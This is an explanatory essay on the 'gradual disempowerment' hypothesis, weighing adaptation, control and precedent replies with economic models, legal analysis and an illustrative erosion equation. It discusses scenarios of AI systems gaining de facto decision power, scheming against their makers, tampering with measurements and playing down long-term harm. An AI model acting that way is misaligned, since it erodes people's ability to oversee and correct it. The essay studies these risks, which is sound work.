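# Institutional resilience and adaptation as objections to gradual AI catastrophe

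## What the erosion hypothesis claims, and the three replies to it

The erosion hypothesis is the claim that gradually replacing people with artificial intelligence could permanently remove human influence over economies, states and cultures. It belongs to the study of existential risk, meaning events that would kill humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Most writing on AI in that field concerns either deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks and new biological weapons, or an abrupt seizure of power by AI systems whose goals differ from those of their makers. The erosion hypothesis requires neither, because people could lose control of their societies through the combined choices of companies, ministries and households that each hand a little more work to machines, often for good reasons.

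The best-known version is *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025), which argues that even slow progress in AI, with no coordinated grab for power by the machines, carries a substantial risk of leaving humanity powerless. That July, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues presented a shorter version, *Position*, at the International Conference on Machine Learning. Some supporters go further. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger thezvi treats erosion as the default if nothing more dramatic goes wrong first, and thinks humans would be unlikely to survive it for long.

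### The six claims

The argument concerns institutions, meaning lasting sets of rules and the organisations that apply them, such as courts, parliaments, markets and tax systems. The coffee trade shows how one of these, the market, can serve people. People want coffee and have money to buy it, so businesses grow, roast and ship it. No official has to order this, and nobody in the chain has to care about coffee drinkers. But the drinkers have money largely because employers need their work and pay for it. If machines do the work, people lose those wages, and businesses lose much of their reason to produce what wage earners like.

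Kulveit and colleagues build the general case out of six claims:

1. Large societal systems such as governments and economies shape humanity's future, and at present they mostly produce what people want. Nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. People keep these systems in line in two ways, by deliberate acts such as voting and choosing what to buy, and simply by supplying the labour and thought on which the systems run. The importance of the supply is easy to miss, because nobody has ever seen a society without it.
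3. If the systems come to rely less on human labour and thought, people's hold on them weakens in both respects, and what they produce may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one can make trouble in the others worse.
6. If the drift goes far enough, above all in several systems at once, people lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes. In the end they may be unable to keep themselves alive.

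People exercise explicit control over institutions when they deliberately steer them by voting, suing, striking or boycotting. They also have influence because institutions depend on them for work, taxes, soldiers, customers or consent, which gives institutions a reason to serve people even when nobody forces them to. The argument relies mostly on this dependence. A state funded by taxes on its citizens' wages has to keep them working and reasonably content, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state funded by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to ensure that its citizens are represented. The citizens may still vote, but the state's need for their taxes no longer reinforces their votes.

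Competition drives this process. A firm that keeps people in jobs that machines do better and more cheaply loses business to a firm that does not, and Kulveit and colleagues expect similar pressure on governments and producers of culture. So the process can happen without anyone intending it. It does not require dishonest machines either, because AI that never lied could still do a great deal of harm through ruthless optimisation. In the LessWrong discussion of *gradual disempowerment*, one of the paper's co-authors told critics that much of the harm in unethical business and mass manipulation comes from such optimisation, without outright lies.

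### Degrees of disempowerment and of control

"Disempowerment" covers two different conditions. In relative disempowerment, people live well but have a shrinking share of influence over what happens. Suppose that all income in a country adds up to 100 units and people receive all of it. Some decades later the total is 2,000 and people receive 200. At unchanged prices they can buy twice as much as before, but their share of all spending has fallen from 100 per cent to 10. Absolute disempowerment means that people can no longer secure even their basic needs.

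Relative disempowerment can turn into absolute disempowerment. If AI-run businesses bid up the price of land and energy until a basic living costs 250 units, an income of 200 no longer buys one, even if it is higher than before. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), a theoretical paper on bargaining between people and AI, contains a version of this worry, in which an AI that can outbid people for land, energy and materials reduces what they would have left if bargaining broke down.

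Control can also be nominal or effective. Nominal control is the formal right to decide, whether or not it changes what happens. Effective control is the ability to change what happens, with consequences people are willing to accept. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how nominal control can remain while effective control declines. An organisation that runs its payments or logistics through an AI system may keep the legal authority to shut the system down, and physical access to the machines, yet become less and less able to do so because it has no workable alternative. It can avoid this by maintaining an independent fallback, keeping staff who know the work and rehearsing the changeover, which can make interruptions manageable again.

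Control is an even looser idea when applied to humanity as a whole, because no person or institution runs humanity or sets its goals. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) therefore defines control at this scale as a collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine humanity's future. By this definition, people can lose control without any single failure, through an accumulation of local delegations, many of them rational for whoever made them.

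### Two related accounts

Other authors have described slow catastrophes, and their versions differ in ways that affect which evidence counts. In the 2019 essay *What Failure Looks Like*, Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what their designers or users intend), describes a catastrophe that starts with AI systems that optimize for measurable stand-ins for what people want. Kulveit and colleagues hold that human influence could erode even if each system followed its designer's intentions.

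*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises the "Perfect Storm", a scenario of accumulating harms that the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh published in 2025. The scenario combines manipulation by AI assistants, threats to digital and biological security and to shared knowledge, surveillance and the loss of trust, economic destabilisation, and violations of rights. Each harm is fairly mild compared with a takeover, but together they wear down the systems that would normally absorb a shock, until some sequence of events causes an irreversible collapse of society.

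In Kasirzadeh's account institutions break, while in the one Kulveit and colleagues give, they may run better than ever but stop serving people. A government that survives every AI-related shock is therefore evidence against Kasirzadeh's scenario, but much weaker evidence against the other, because a government can be sturdy and still not need its citizens.

### The adaptation reply

According to the adaptation reply, institutions notice harm and change their rules and practices before the loss becomes permanent. Its proponents can accept that AI weakens people's position for a time, but they deny that this drift becomes permanent because they think institutions will correct it. Correction here means the whole process by which an institution detects a harm, stops it and repairs the damage.

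Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, are the best-known proponents of this view. They add that diffusion, the spread of a technology into use, is slow enough to give institutions time to adapt.

Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, offers a sociological version. He complains that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues include only positive feedback in their scenarios, so that each harm makes the next one worse. Real societies also contain negative feedback, in which a harm provokes a reaction that checks it. People form a view of what a technology is doing to them and organise around it, which changes what happens next. The standard example of a belief changing events is a bank run, in which customers who believe that a bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money, even if its finances are sound. A widespread belief that AI is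 about to make people powerless could have large effects too, and some of them would obstruct the process that people fear.

Jedlička points to the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and to the Hollywood writers who sought protection against AI through collective bargaining and strikes in 2023. He adds that the workers AI threatens are often highly skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than the machine-breakers were. He also doubts that disempowerment would be global, because the European Union, China and the United States govern AI through very different institutions and will probably adopt it at different speeds.

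However, he expects organised conflict rather than a calm adjustment, perhaps between a bloc whose livelihoods depend on AI and a resistance movement of those it has displaced. He coins the term "social singularity" for a rupture in society that could be caused merely by people anticipating very powerful AI. He also describes lock-in, in which early choices become hard to reverse because so much has been built around them. His case against the picture of a passive society is strong, but it leaves open whether the reaction would repair anything.

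The other main argument is that erosion is slow, which leaves time to respond. The rough notes *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, posted on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety researchers, contrast erosion with a coup or a takeover by AI. By the time a coup is apparent, it may be too late to respond, and powerful actors will be pushing to complete it. Erosion can be studied as it unfolds, with help from better AI, and more people have a reason to act as it gets worse. On this view, much of the work on erosion can wait.

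Kulveit and colleagues anticipate this objection. They answer that people might well notice the process and still fail to stop it, because companies that profit from replacing workers can use those profits to shape policy and public opinion. In their account, failures in one system thus worsen failures in the others.

### The control reply

Proponents of the control reply reject an earlier step in the argument, the inference that people lose influence when they no longer do the work. They say that humans stay in charge because they own AI systems, make the laws that govern them and can switch them off. If they are right, there is no loss for institutions to correct.

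*thoughts on gradual disempowerment* contains the fullest statement of this argument. People who have lost their wages would still own the capital and collect its income. AI may come to produce nearly everything that people read and watch, but people with money would still decide what to pay for. Those who let AI exploit their weaknesses would visibly do badly and lose status, and others would copy the people who were flourishing.

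On the state, the author asks who, concretely, would lose power and how. A few countries and a few companies lead in AI, and perhaps a few dozen people run them. If alignment works, each of those people can have a truthful and extremely capable assistant that warns them of the coming loss of power. They also deal with each other repeatedly, so although one side may gain by cheating once, the others can retaliate later, and cooperation can last. The author finds it hard to see how such a group would compete itself out of power.

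This defence covers only some humans, since the author grants that most people might lose influence to a small elite of owners, executives and officials. The control reply therefore has a broad version, in which people in general stay in charge, and a narrow one, in which at least some humans do. The narrow version is enough to refute the claim that all of humanity loses its influence, but it would be little comfort to most people. The author guesses that everyone being disempowered even though alignment is solved is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

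A critic in the LessWrong discussion names three conditions for the reply to work: AI systems do not lie egregiously to their makers or tamper with measurements, nobody grants AI strong property rights before it is reliably aligned, and no world-threatening war breaks out. The critic was not sure of the honesty condition, and put the chance of scheming (AI systems deceiving people in pursuit of their own ends) at perhaps 20 per cent for systems able to replace humans. The co-author who replied accepted that AI might get no such legal rights but expected it to gain decision-making power in practice, because competition rewards handing decisions over and oversight is hard. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether legal ownership would give humans effective control.

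The notes also try to construct the best case against the control reply, which their author found more convincing than expected. In their scenario, there are some twenty leading AI companies in several rival blocs, and hundreds of smaller firms that adapt their products. The AI does not seek power but is slightly misaligned, and users who let it act freely gain an advantage over their neighbours. People come to see no harm in AI spending resources on its own ends. They prefer assistants that play down the long-term harm, and they treat warnings as an attack on their status. Those who insist on truthful AI keep some influence but become a shrinking minority. Owners keep their legal rights, but fewer and fewer care to use them.

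A commenter on another LessWrong post, *the risk of gradual disempowerment from ai*, says the AI safety researchers Ryan Greenblatt and Fabien Roger hold a milder sceptical view, that erosion is a problem but hardly an existential threat by itself.

### The precedent reply

The precedent reply is that earlier waves of automation left institutions stronger, so AI probably will too. In its strongest form, the argument is that machines have already taken over most of the work people did two centuries ago, and in that time industrial countries extended the vote, built schools and courts, and created public insurance. New work appeared, and richer states became better able to govern. Yet observers at the time could have argued, much as Kulveit and colleagues do now, that employers and rulers would soon have no reason to care about superfluous workers. On this view, anyone who predicts that AI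 will weaken institutions needs to explain what has changed.

This reply is an objection to the premise that AI differs in kind from earlier machines, and it has no obvious defender in the debate. Kulveit and colleagues raise it themselves when they ask whether technological disruption has usually improved human welfare. They answer that it did so only while economies, states and cultures needed people to take part. They note that past regimes seized property, revoked rights and committed genocide, but that every one of them still depended on people and eventually collapsed if it failed to support basic human needs. Looms replaced weavers, but employers still needed mechanics, whereas the hypothesis concerns machines that could replace the mechanics too.

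Matthew Barnett comes close to the precedent reply in a comment under Kulveit's forum post *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). He observes that groups often lose relative power as economies grow, and that the aristocracy declined with the industrial revolution and few people regretted it. But he uses this precedent to argue that a peaceful loss of human power could be good, so he accepts the loss and disputes only that it would be bad. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* likewise suggests that handing decisions to well-aligned AI might be wise, given how flawed human decision-makers are. Both raise questions of value, which evidence about how institutions have behaved can't answer.

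### How far the replies depend on one another

A sceptic does not need all three replies to be true, and refuting one does not refute the others. For example, a ministry might automate its decisions on welfare benefits and let the old staff go. Some years later, the system might be wrongly refusing thousands of claims, with no official able to overrule it because nobody remembers how to do the work by hand. The ministry would then have lost effective control. But if the courts ordered a change and the ministry spent two years rebuilding its staff and paying the people it wrongly refused, the failure would still have been corrected.

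In another version of the story, the minister could replace the system next week at modest cost but prefers not to, so the claimants never get their money. Correction has failed even though a human was in charge throughout.

The precedent reply is also independent of the other two. AI might be unlike any earlier machine and still stay under its owners' control. Or it might resemble the electricity grid, which no government could switch off without causing intolerable harm, and still leave institutions stronger. The one real link is between adaptation and control. Somebody has to carry out a correction, so the adaptation reply can survive a temporary loss of effective control but not a permanent and universal one.

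### What different kinds of evidence can show

Theoretical models show which conclusions follow from which assumptions. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* includes a theorem that the gains from trading with humans go to zero as AI's dependence on humans ends. According to the paper, institutions can still protect a weak party by making conflict harmful to the strong one, provided that the harm stays large relative to what AI can produce. Laws that remain binding after people have lost their leverage would also work, but the protection would then depend entirely on whoever enforces them. A sceptic can use such a model to see exactly which assumption to dispute, but the model cannot establish whether AI's dependence on humans will end.

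Legal analysis can establish who has the right to stop or change a system, and so who nominally controls it, but not whether people would accept the losses from using that right. Historical studies can examine the effects that matter over the decades in which institutions change, but every case comes from a world that still needed human labour. They can therefore test whether societies usually adapt to machines that replace some workers, but not directly what happens when machines could replace nearly all of them.

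Comparisons between countries are somewhat more relevant, because governments already differ in how much they need their people. A state with large oil revenues, for example, needs less tax from its citizens. But such states differ from others in many other ways, so a correlation may have another cause, and even the richest of them needs soldiers and clerks.

An experiment can isolate a cause. Researchers can give some participants faulty automated advice, withhold it from others, and count how many follow it into error. But such studies are far from real conditions, since they may last only an hour and test individuals with no career at stake rather than whole institutions such as ministries. Case reports show in detail how long a real organisation took to discover and stop a harmful system, but they leave out failures that nobody noticed and, usually, problems that a competent official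 fixed quickly.

Measurements of AI in use are the most current evidence and the easiest to misread, because rising delegation is what the erosion hypothesis predicts for the early years and also what anyone would expect of a useful, well-governed technology. Deciding between rival hypotheses takes discriminating evidence, meaning an observation that is clearly more likely if one hypothesis is true than if the other is. Suppose an observer gives the erosion hypothesis and the adaptation reply equal odds, and thinks a new law on AI is 90 per cent likely if institutions are adapting and 80 per cent likely if they are eroding. If the law passes, the observer's confidence in adaptation should rise from 50 per cent to only about 53. A costly decision to take a harmful system out of service and put people back in charge might instead be 60 per cent likely if institutions are adapting and 15 per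 cent likely if they are eroding, in which case observing it should raise that confidence from 50 per cent to 80.

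## Theory: whether institutions correct themselves fast enough

The adaptation reply allows for some losses of human influence, but it requires institutions to notice and reverse them faster than new ones accumulate, and to remain able to do so as AI spreads through them. Theory can identify what would speed up or slow down the losses and their correction, and the conditions under which a slow loss would become permanent, but it cannot supply the actual speeds.

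### Slow diffusion

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, 2025) argues that institutions have time to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" because they think it is a tool people can keep under control, and that its large effects on the economy and society will take decades to arrive. The term does not mean unimportant, since they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too.

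Narayanan and Kapoor divide the progress of a technology into stages. Invention is the development of new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption happens when a person, team or firm decides to use a product, and diffusion may then require firms to reorganise and laws and customs to change. Each stage has its own speed limit, so a sudden advance in the laboratory does not produce an equally sudden change in society. They think this would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast.

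Where mistakes are dangerous, safety concerns limit how fast organisations adopt AI. In earlier work, the two authors listed about 50 ways in which organisations use machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most relied on simple statistical techniques that are decades old. Newer methods can fail in ways that are hard to foresee. A tool from the software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly relied on doctors having already made the diagnosis it was supposed to predict. Regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration, which supervises medical devices, make rules to guard against such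 failures.

Elsewhere, the need to reorganise limits how fast organisations can benefit from AI. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. The benefits did not appear in productivity statistics until nearly forty years after Thomas Edison's first central generating station. Much of what an organisation knows is also unwritten, so AI developers may have to learn it sector by sector, and sometimes firm by firm. As automation makes some tasks cheap, people move to others, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of those to consist of controlling AI. They present all this as the median outcome, not a certainty.

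If the essay is right that AI will spread slowly, institutions will have time to adapt, but someone still has to use that time to protect people. Its example of a successful response is the new curbs on trading that followed the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden plunge in US share prices to which automated high-frequency trading probably contributed. The curbs included circuit breakers, which halt the market when prices move too sharply. But every trader could see the crash happen, whereas a ministry that loses one experienced caseworker a year to automation has no single event to alert it, and nobody may ever feel the need to respond.

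Electrification also offers limited reassurance as a precedent, because by the time the gains arrived, factory owners had rebuilt their plants around electric power and could not have returned to steam at a tolerable cost. If AI spreads in the same way, institutions will reorganise around it during the decades of diffusion. A firm that learns to run without staff has adapted, and so has a parliament that learns to restrain such firms, but only the parliament's adaptation protects human influence. Slow diffusion is therefore compatible with the erosion hypothesis, which does not depend on rapid change. It supports the adaptation reply only if the people who would correct the harm act faster than the technology spreads.

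### Backlash

Jedlička's argument relies on resistance rather than slow diffusion. He somewhat overstates his case when he complains that the gradual scenarios contain no negative feedback. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether states, markets and cultures might keep one another in check, and argue that these checks can fail. The disagreement is about how strong the checks are.

Several of Jedlička's mechanisms could slow or redirect erosion. Beliefs about AI can change events, as beliefs do in a bank run, and they matter more once people organise around them. His example is Karl Marx, whose diagnosis of industrial society became the programme of mass movements and gave their opponents something to organise against. Jedlička expects people to mobilise and countermobilise over AI in the same way.

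Differences between political systems could check erosion too. The European Union's long tradition of protecting workers and regulating markets may help it absorb the shock of lost jobs. The Chinese Communist Party has enough control over the economy to restrain the use of AI if it wants to. AI systems that prescribe and monitor behaviour could also provoke large-scale reactance, the psychological tendency to try to win back a freedom that someone seems to be taking away.

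Other mechanisms in the same paper favour erosion, or could. One is lock-in, as when the British Gauge Act of 1846 settled a contest between rival widths of railway track. Early decisions about training data, or about whether companies release their models openly, may have similarly lasting effects on AI. Another is attachment. Jedlička cites an experiment in which children formed strong bonds within days with robots that could not speak, and treated them as a source of security when their mothers were away. People who grow up with such companions may well defend them. And if the Chinese Communist Party restrains AI, it protects its own influence, but not necessarily that of Chinese citizens.

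He does not claim to know how the conflict he expects would end. He allows that an uprising might fail and strengthen the existing order, delaying change for decades or setting a society's path permanently. He also warns against survivorship bias, the mistake of judging a danger only by the cases people survived. Societies have often escaped technological traps, but this does not guarantee that they will escape one involving machines more intelligent than people. He accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupts them.

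People can therefore resist and fail. Whether their resistance corrects anything depends on how much those in power would lose by ignoring or suppressing it.

### Why elites extended the vote

The economist Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson developed the standard formal account of how popular unrest changes institutions. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), they ask why the rich men who governed nineteenth-century Europe gave the vote to poorer people who would use it to tax them, in reforms such as Britain's Reform Act of 1832.

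In their model, a rich elite controls the government and a poor majority has no vote but can revolt. Revolution destroys part of the economy, so it is worth attempting only in occasional periods when the poor are well organised or the state is weak. In such a period the elite can offer money, but it cannot credibly promise to keep paying once the danger has passed. Extending the vote makes the commitment credible because it gives the majority control over later decisions about taxes.

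An example with invented numbers illustrates the mechanism. Suppose the elite can transfer at most 10 units a year to the poor, who value each year's income at 90 per cent of the previous year's, and a revolution would be worth 60 to the poor. If the poor could threaten revolution every year, they could extract 10 every year, a stream worth 100 today, and would have no reason to revolt. If the opportunity comes on average one year in ten, they get 10 now and can expect later payments worth only 9, for a total of 19. That is less than 60, so transfers alone would not prevent a revolution, but giving the poor the vote would, because it secures the full stream of 100. The elite dislikes paying this but would lose even more in a revolution.

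One implication is that a rare threat can promote democracy more than a constant one. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest this may be why Germany, which had a very strong socialist movement, built a welfare state before it became a full democracy.

If AI makes unrest easier to suppress and the value of a revolution falls from 60 to 15, occasional payments worth 19 are now enough to prevent one, and the elite can keep the vote to itself. If the value falls to zero, the payments stop too. The elite might also use force directly, and later versions of Acemoglu and Robinson's model let it do so when repression leaves it better off than conceding.

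Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to expect both changes. A state with advanced AI might predict protests and break them up before they put pressure on the government. Today's governments also depend on soldiers and police officers who can refuse an order, or stand aside while others overthrow the government. They therefore cannot treat the population they recruit from too badly. Automated forces could remove that restraint.

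The model applies less directly to existing democracies. In the 2000 version, Acemoglu and Robinson assume that the elite cannot take the vote back, so cheaper repression would prevent new concessions without cancelling old ones. They dropped this assumption in *A Theory of Political Transitions* (2001), in which the elite may stage a coup against a democracy if a coup is cheap enough, putting existing rights at risk as well.

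Two features of the model limit how much it can support the erosion hypothesis. First, it offers only one of several explanations of democracy. If governments extended the vote mainly because rival parties wanted new supporters, or because they needed willing soldiers, then how easily they could suppress a riot matters less. Second, a human elite stays in charge throughout the model, so easier repression does not remove human influence altogether. The full erosion hypothesis also requires an explanation of why the elite would lose control.

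### Competition and shifted burdens

Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition may keep rulers and owners from correcting a problem even when they see it. The pressure that leads firms to replace workers with AI also leads them to reduce human oversight of it, because oversight slows it down. Governments face especially strong pressure in defence, where falling behind a rival may be dangerous. Existing law can add to the pressure, because employers must pay minimum wages and social contributions and meet safety standards for human workers, but face few equivalent costs for AI systems.

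Competition can also do damage before the technology is ready. If a firm expects AI to take over some kind of work in ten years, it has little reason to train people for that work now, and young people have little reason to learn it. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment. It weakens the argument from slow diffusion, because expectations can spread much faster than working products. A country could run short of the experts it needs to check or replace an AI system while the system is still barely in use.

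Within one country, though, governments know how to handle competitive pressure. A firm that alone pays a decent wage may lose business to its rivals, but a minimum wage binds them too. A rule requiring human review of certain decisions could work similarly. No legislature can bind both the United States and China, so the pressure should be hardest to resist between countries. Jedlička's view here conflicts directly with that of Kulveit and colleagues. He expects countries to go on adopting AI at different speeds, while their argument suggests that slower countries will have to catch up or lose influence. Neither side estimates how large the penalty for slowness would be.

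One system might still correct another, as when a state regulates a market that harms its customers. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the links between systems transmit harmful influence as readily as good influence. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its profits to shape government policy and public attitudes to smoking. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI systems might exploit these links more effectively than people do.

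Tobacco is an awkward example for the argument that AI could cause a gradual catastrophe, because many governments did eventually tax cigarettes heavily and ban advertising, and smoking declined. The case supports the claim that a rich industry can delay correction by decades, with terrible harm, but not that it can prevent correction forever. The reversal was possible because the doctors and voters who turned against tobacco did not depend on cigarette companies for their incomes or for nearly everything they read. To show that AI could prevent correction permanently, the argument has to establish that AI would remove this independence.

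Some remedies may weaken people in another way. Suppose that AI has taken most jobs, and a government responds by taxing AI companies and paying every citizen an income. Nobody starves, and by most measures the policy succeeds. But citizens now depend on the government for their income, and the government no longer needs their taxes. It can threaten the income of a troublesome group, which has no taxes to withhold in return. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden, because the policy repairs the economy by making people rely on the state to treat them well when it has less reason to do so.

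They see the same difficulty in culture. A state that protects its citizens from manipulative AI content gains the power to decide what they may see. Giving citizens more control over the state guards against abuse of that power, but it also makes the state more vulnerable to AI-driven culture that changes what citizens want.

These outcomes are possible, not certain, and they depend partly on how a remedy is designed. Citizens who owned shares in AI companies would depend less on each year's budget than citizens who received a monthly grant, although they would still need a state willing to enforce their ownership. Pensioners in many countries live largely on public money, yet they are among the voters politicians fear most. This is some evidence that people can depend on the state without becoming powerless, but those states still depend on taxes from people who work.

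### Whether AI weakens the capacity to adapt

To correct harm, institutions need the ability as well as the time and motive discussed so far. In *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2025), Boston University law professors Hartzog and Silbey argue that the use of AI wears this ability away. They focus on civic institutions, such as the rule of law, universities and the free press. By "institution" they mean the norms and shared understandings of a field such as medicine, rather than organisations such as hospitals.

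Hartzog and Silbey think the great strength of institutions is that they can change while people continue to accept their authority. The March of Dimes, an American charity founded to fight polio, turned to preventing birth defects and premature births after the polio vaccine succeeded. They say such changes come from people inside institutions who know the work, have recognised roles and are independent enough to use their own judgement.

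They argue that AI damages all of this. Staff who hand skilled work to a machine get out of practice, and experienced employees no longer pass their knowledge to successors who adapt it to new conditions. Automation also removes the points in a process where somebody could stop and object. One of their examples is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who disobeyed orders by not reporting an apparent American missile launch, which turned out to be a system error. In an automated chain of command, nobody would have been in his position to make that decision. People who deal with chatbots instead of colleagues also get less practice handling disagreement, and institutions can't change without disagreement.

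If this argument is sound, it weakens the adaptation reply more than the argument from competition does. Slow diffusion would give institutions time to prepare, but they would be losing the means to prepare during that time. Hartzog and Silbey cite an earlier book by Narayanan and Kapoor but reach nearly the opposite conclusion about what institutions can manage.

Some scholars have proposed that public bodies adopt AI only if a named human remains accountable, staff can check that the system works, and the system does not reduce the body's legitimacy. Hartzog and Silbey reply that people under pressure to save time and money will not keep to such conditions for long, and that AI would substantially harm institutions even at its best.

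They call AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions", but their evidence does not justify such a sweeping conclusion. They rely on sociological theory and a range of examples, without comparing similar institutions that do and do not use AI. They also do not estimate how fast the capacity to adapt declines, or whether training and rehearsal could preserve it.

In a reply to Hartzog and Silbey, Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, argues that they should compare AI with the flawed institutions that exist, not with institutions as they are supposed to work. For a person who cannot afford a lawyer, the alternative to a chatbot is no help at all. The law professor Paul Horwitz discusses the reply in an April 2026 review for Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship.

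Horwitz thinks this objection partly misses the point, because the article is about the relationships and norms that hold an institution together, and these can decay even while the institution delivers more services. But he observes that respect for roles and rules was declining well before the current AI systems arrived, and he compares AI to an accelerant poured on a house that is already burning. If he is right, further decline in universities or newspapers would not by itself show that AI caused the decline.

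### A model of erosion and correction

A small model makes the comparison of speeds exact. It was made for this text as an illustration and uses invented numbers, so its results are not estimates of anything in the real world. Its equation has the same form as one the ecologist Richard Levins used in 1969 to describe how much of its available habitat a species occupies.

Let h be the human share of influence, from 0 (none) to 1 (all of it). Let e be the erosion rate and c the strength of correction, both per year. The share then changes at the rate

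dh/dt = −e·h + c·h·(1 − h)

The term −e·h represents erosion, in which people lose a fraction e of their remaining influence, h, each year. The term c·h·(1 − h) represents correction. It grows with the influence already lost, 1 − h, because a larger loss gives people more to repair, and with h, because people need some influence to carry out a repair.

The share stops changing when the two terms cancel, at h = 1 − e/c. With e = 0.05 and c = 0.20, that is 0.75. If people start with all the influence, they lose a quarter of it and keep the rest, even though the pressure from AI never stops. This is roughly the outcome that the adaptation reply describes.

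If e rises to 0.20, equal to c, the only resting point is zero. Starting from 0.75, the share falls to 0.30 after ten years and to about 0.09 after fifty. If e is 0.30, the share falls to about 0.14 after ten years and 0.04 after twenty.

Slower recovery from shocks is a recognisable sign that this threshold is near. If a shock pushes h slightly away from its settled value, the gap shrinks at the rate c − e, so it halves in about 0.69/(c − e) years. With c fixed at 0.20, the figures are as follows.

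| Erosion rate e | Settled share h | Rate of recovery, c − e | Years for a small disturbance to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 4.6 |
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 6.9 |
| 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 13.9 |
| 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 69.3 |

Recovery slows before human influence disappears, which is why recovery time might serve as a warning.

The model's results depend almost entirely on the assumption that people need influence to regain it. Without that assumption, the correction term loses its extra h and becomes c·(1 − h), and the share settles at c/(c + e). That is 0.80 when e is 0.05, 0.50 when e is 0.20, and 0.40 when e is 0.30. The share never reaches zero, and there is no threshold. A defender of the adaptation reply could argue for this version by pointing to courts, which can restore the rights of people who have no other power. The obvious objection, drawing on Acemoglu and Robinson's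 model, is that somebody with power must find it worthwhile to obey the court.

The equation also treats e and c as constants, and much of the theoretical dispute is about how they would change. If decline in one system weakens the others, as Kulveit and colleagues expect, erosion speeds up as people lose influence. Adding 0.10·(1 − h) to the erosion rate in the first example lowers the settled share from 0.75 to 0.50. It also halves the threshold, so that human influence collapses once e reaches 0.10. Backlash of the sort Jedlička describes could instead strengthen correction as the loss grows. If 0.20·(1 − h) is added to c, people keep about 38 per cent of influence even at e = 0.20, where the basic equation leaves them with none. If Hartzog and Silbey are right, c declines as AI spreads. In the first example, a fall in c from 0.20 to 0.05 causes collapse even if erosion doesn't increase.

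The equation assumes that people respond to the current loss, but official statistics and lawsuits can run years behind events. In the first example, if people respond to the loss as it stood more than about ten and a half years earlier, the share swings between neglect and overcorrection instead of settling.

The basic equation also does not produce the permanent loss that the erosion hypothesis claims. If people's share of influence has fallen to one per cent and e then returns to 0.05, their share recovers to 50 per cent in about 33 years. Without a further assumption, the loss is permanent only if erosion outpaces correction indefinitely.

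A minimum level of influence, below which correction fails, would change this. Suppose people can repair institutions only by coordinating, so that correction depends on h² instead of h. With c = 0.20 and e = 0.04, the share settles at about 0.72 if it starts above 0.28, but falls to zero if it starts below. Once e passes 0.05, even a share that had been steady at about one half falls to zero, and lowering e to just under 0.05 does not restore it. Anyone who expects permanent erosion therefore has to argue either that the pressure will never ease or that there is a point beyond which people can no longer organise a recovery.

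A single number for humanity's share of influence also leaves out how that influence is divided among people. A share of 0.75 could be spread across billions of voters, workers and customers, or held almost entirely by the owners of a few companies, and the equation doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

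## Legal analysis: whether owning AI and being able to switch it off amounts to control

If the owners of a few companies ended up with most of humanity's influence, they would still be human. The control reply depends on whether their ownership, and the law behind it, would let them decide what AI does.

### The argument from ownership

*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* argues on economic grounds that people who lost their wages would still collect income from their capital, such as dividends and rent. AI systems might earn wages, but companies could keep adding copies until competition pushed those wages down to the cost of running the systems. Governments could also tax AI earnings at more than 50 per cent and give the money to people.

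Owners would also need to act on what they saw. The LessWrong critic who named three conditions for the control reply expects owners to know what their AI systems are doing and to redirect any whose results they dislike. Politicians could do the same with a government system that did obvious harm. The critic asks what would stop a candidate from winning an election by pointing out that people were starving while the state built gold statues in honour of AI.

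In reply, a *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author doubted that owners know much about what their companies do even now. The co-author had little idea what the companies in their own portfolio were doing, and suspected that many chief executives do not understand most of what happens in their firms. Even executives who notice a harmful practice may be under competitive pressure to continue it. The critic replied that companies still serve their shareholders fairly well, which is why people happily buy shares in businesses they never follow. That is a good reason to expect owners to keep receiving an income, but a weaker reason to expect them to decide what the companies do.

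Matthew Barnett, commenting under the forum post *Gradual Disempowerment*, compares people in an AI-run economy to retirees, who live on savings, investments and state benefits. He says people could likewise trade their land, businesses and shares for whatever AI produces. He adds that the rest of society could already easily kill or rob any individual, yet most people do not live in fear because the law protects them. Ian Turner asks in reply whether chimpanzees or dolphins could have set up a legal mechanism to keep humans out of their habitats. He adds that if AIs earn better returns on capital than people do, they may eventually own all of it.

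The comparison with retirees leaves out why their rights are secure. The judges and officials who uphold a pensioner's claims expect to grow old and need the same protection, whereas an AI system running the pension office would have no such expectation. Most people also own very little, and *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* warns of a static society with a permanent ruling caste. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do nearly any intellectual work a person can.)

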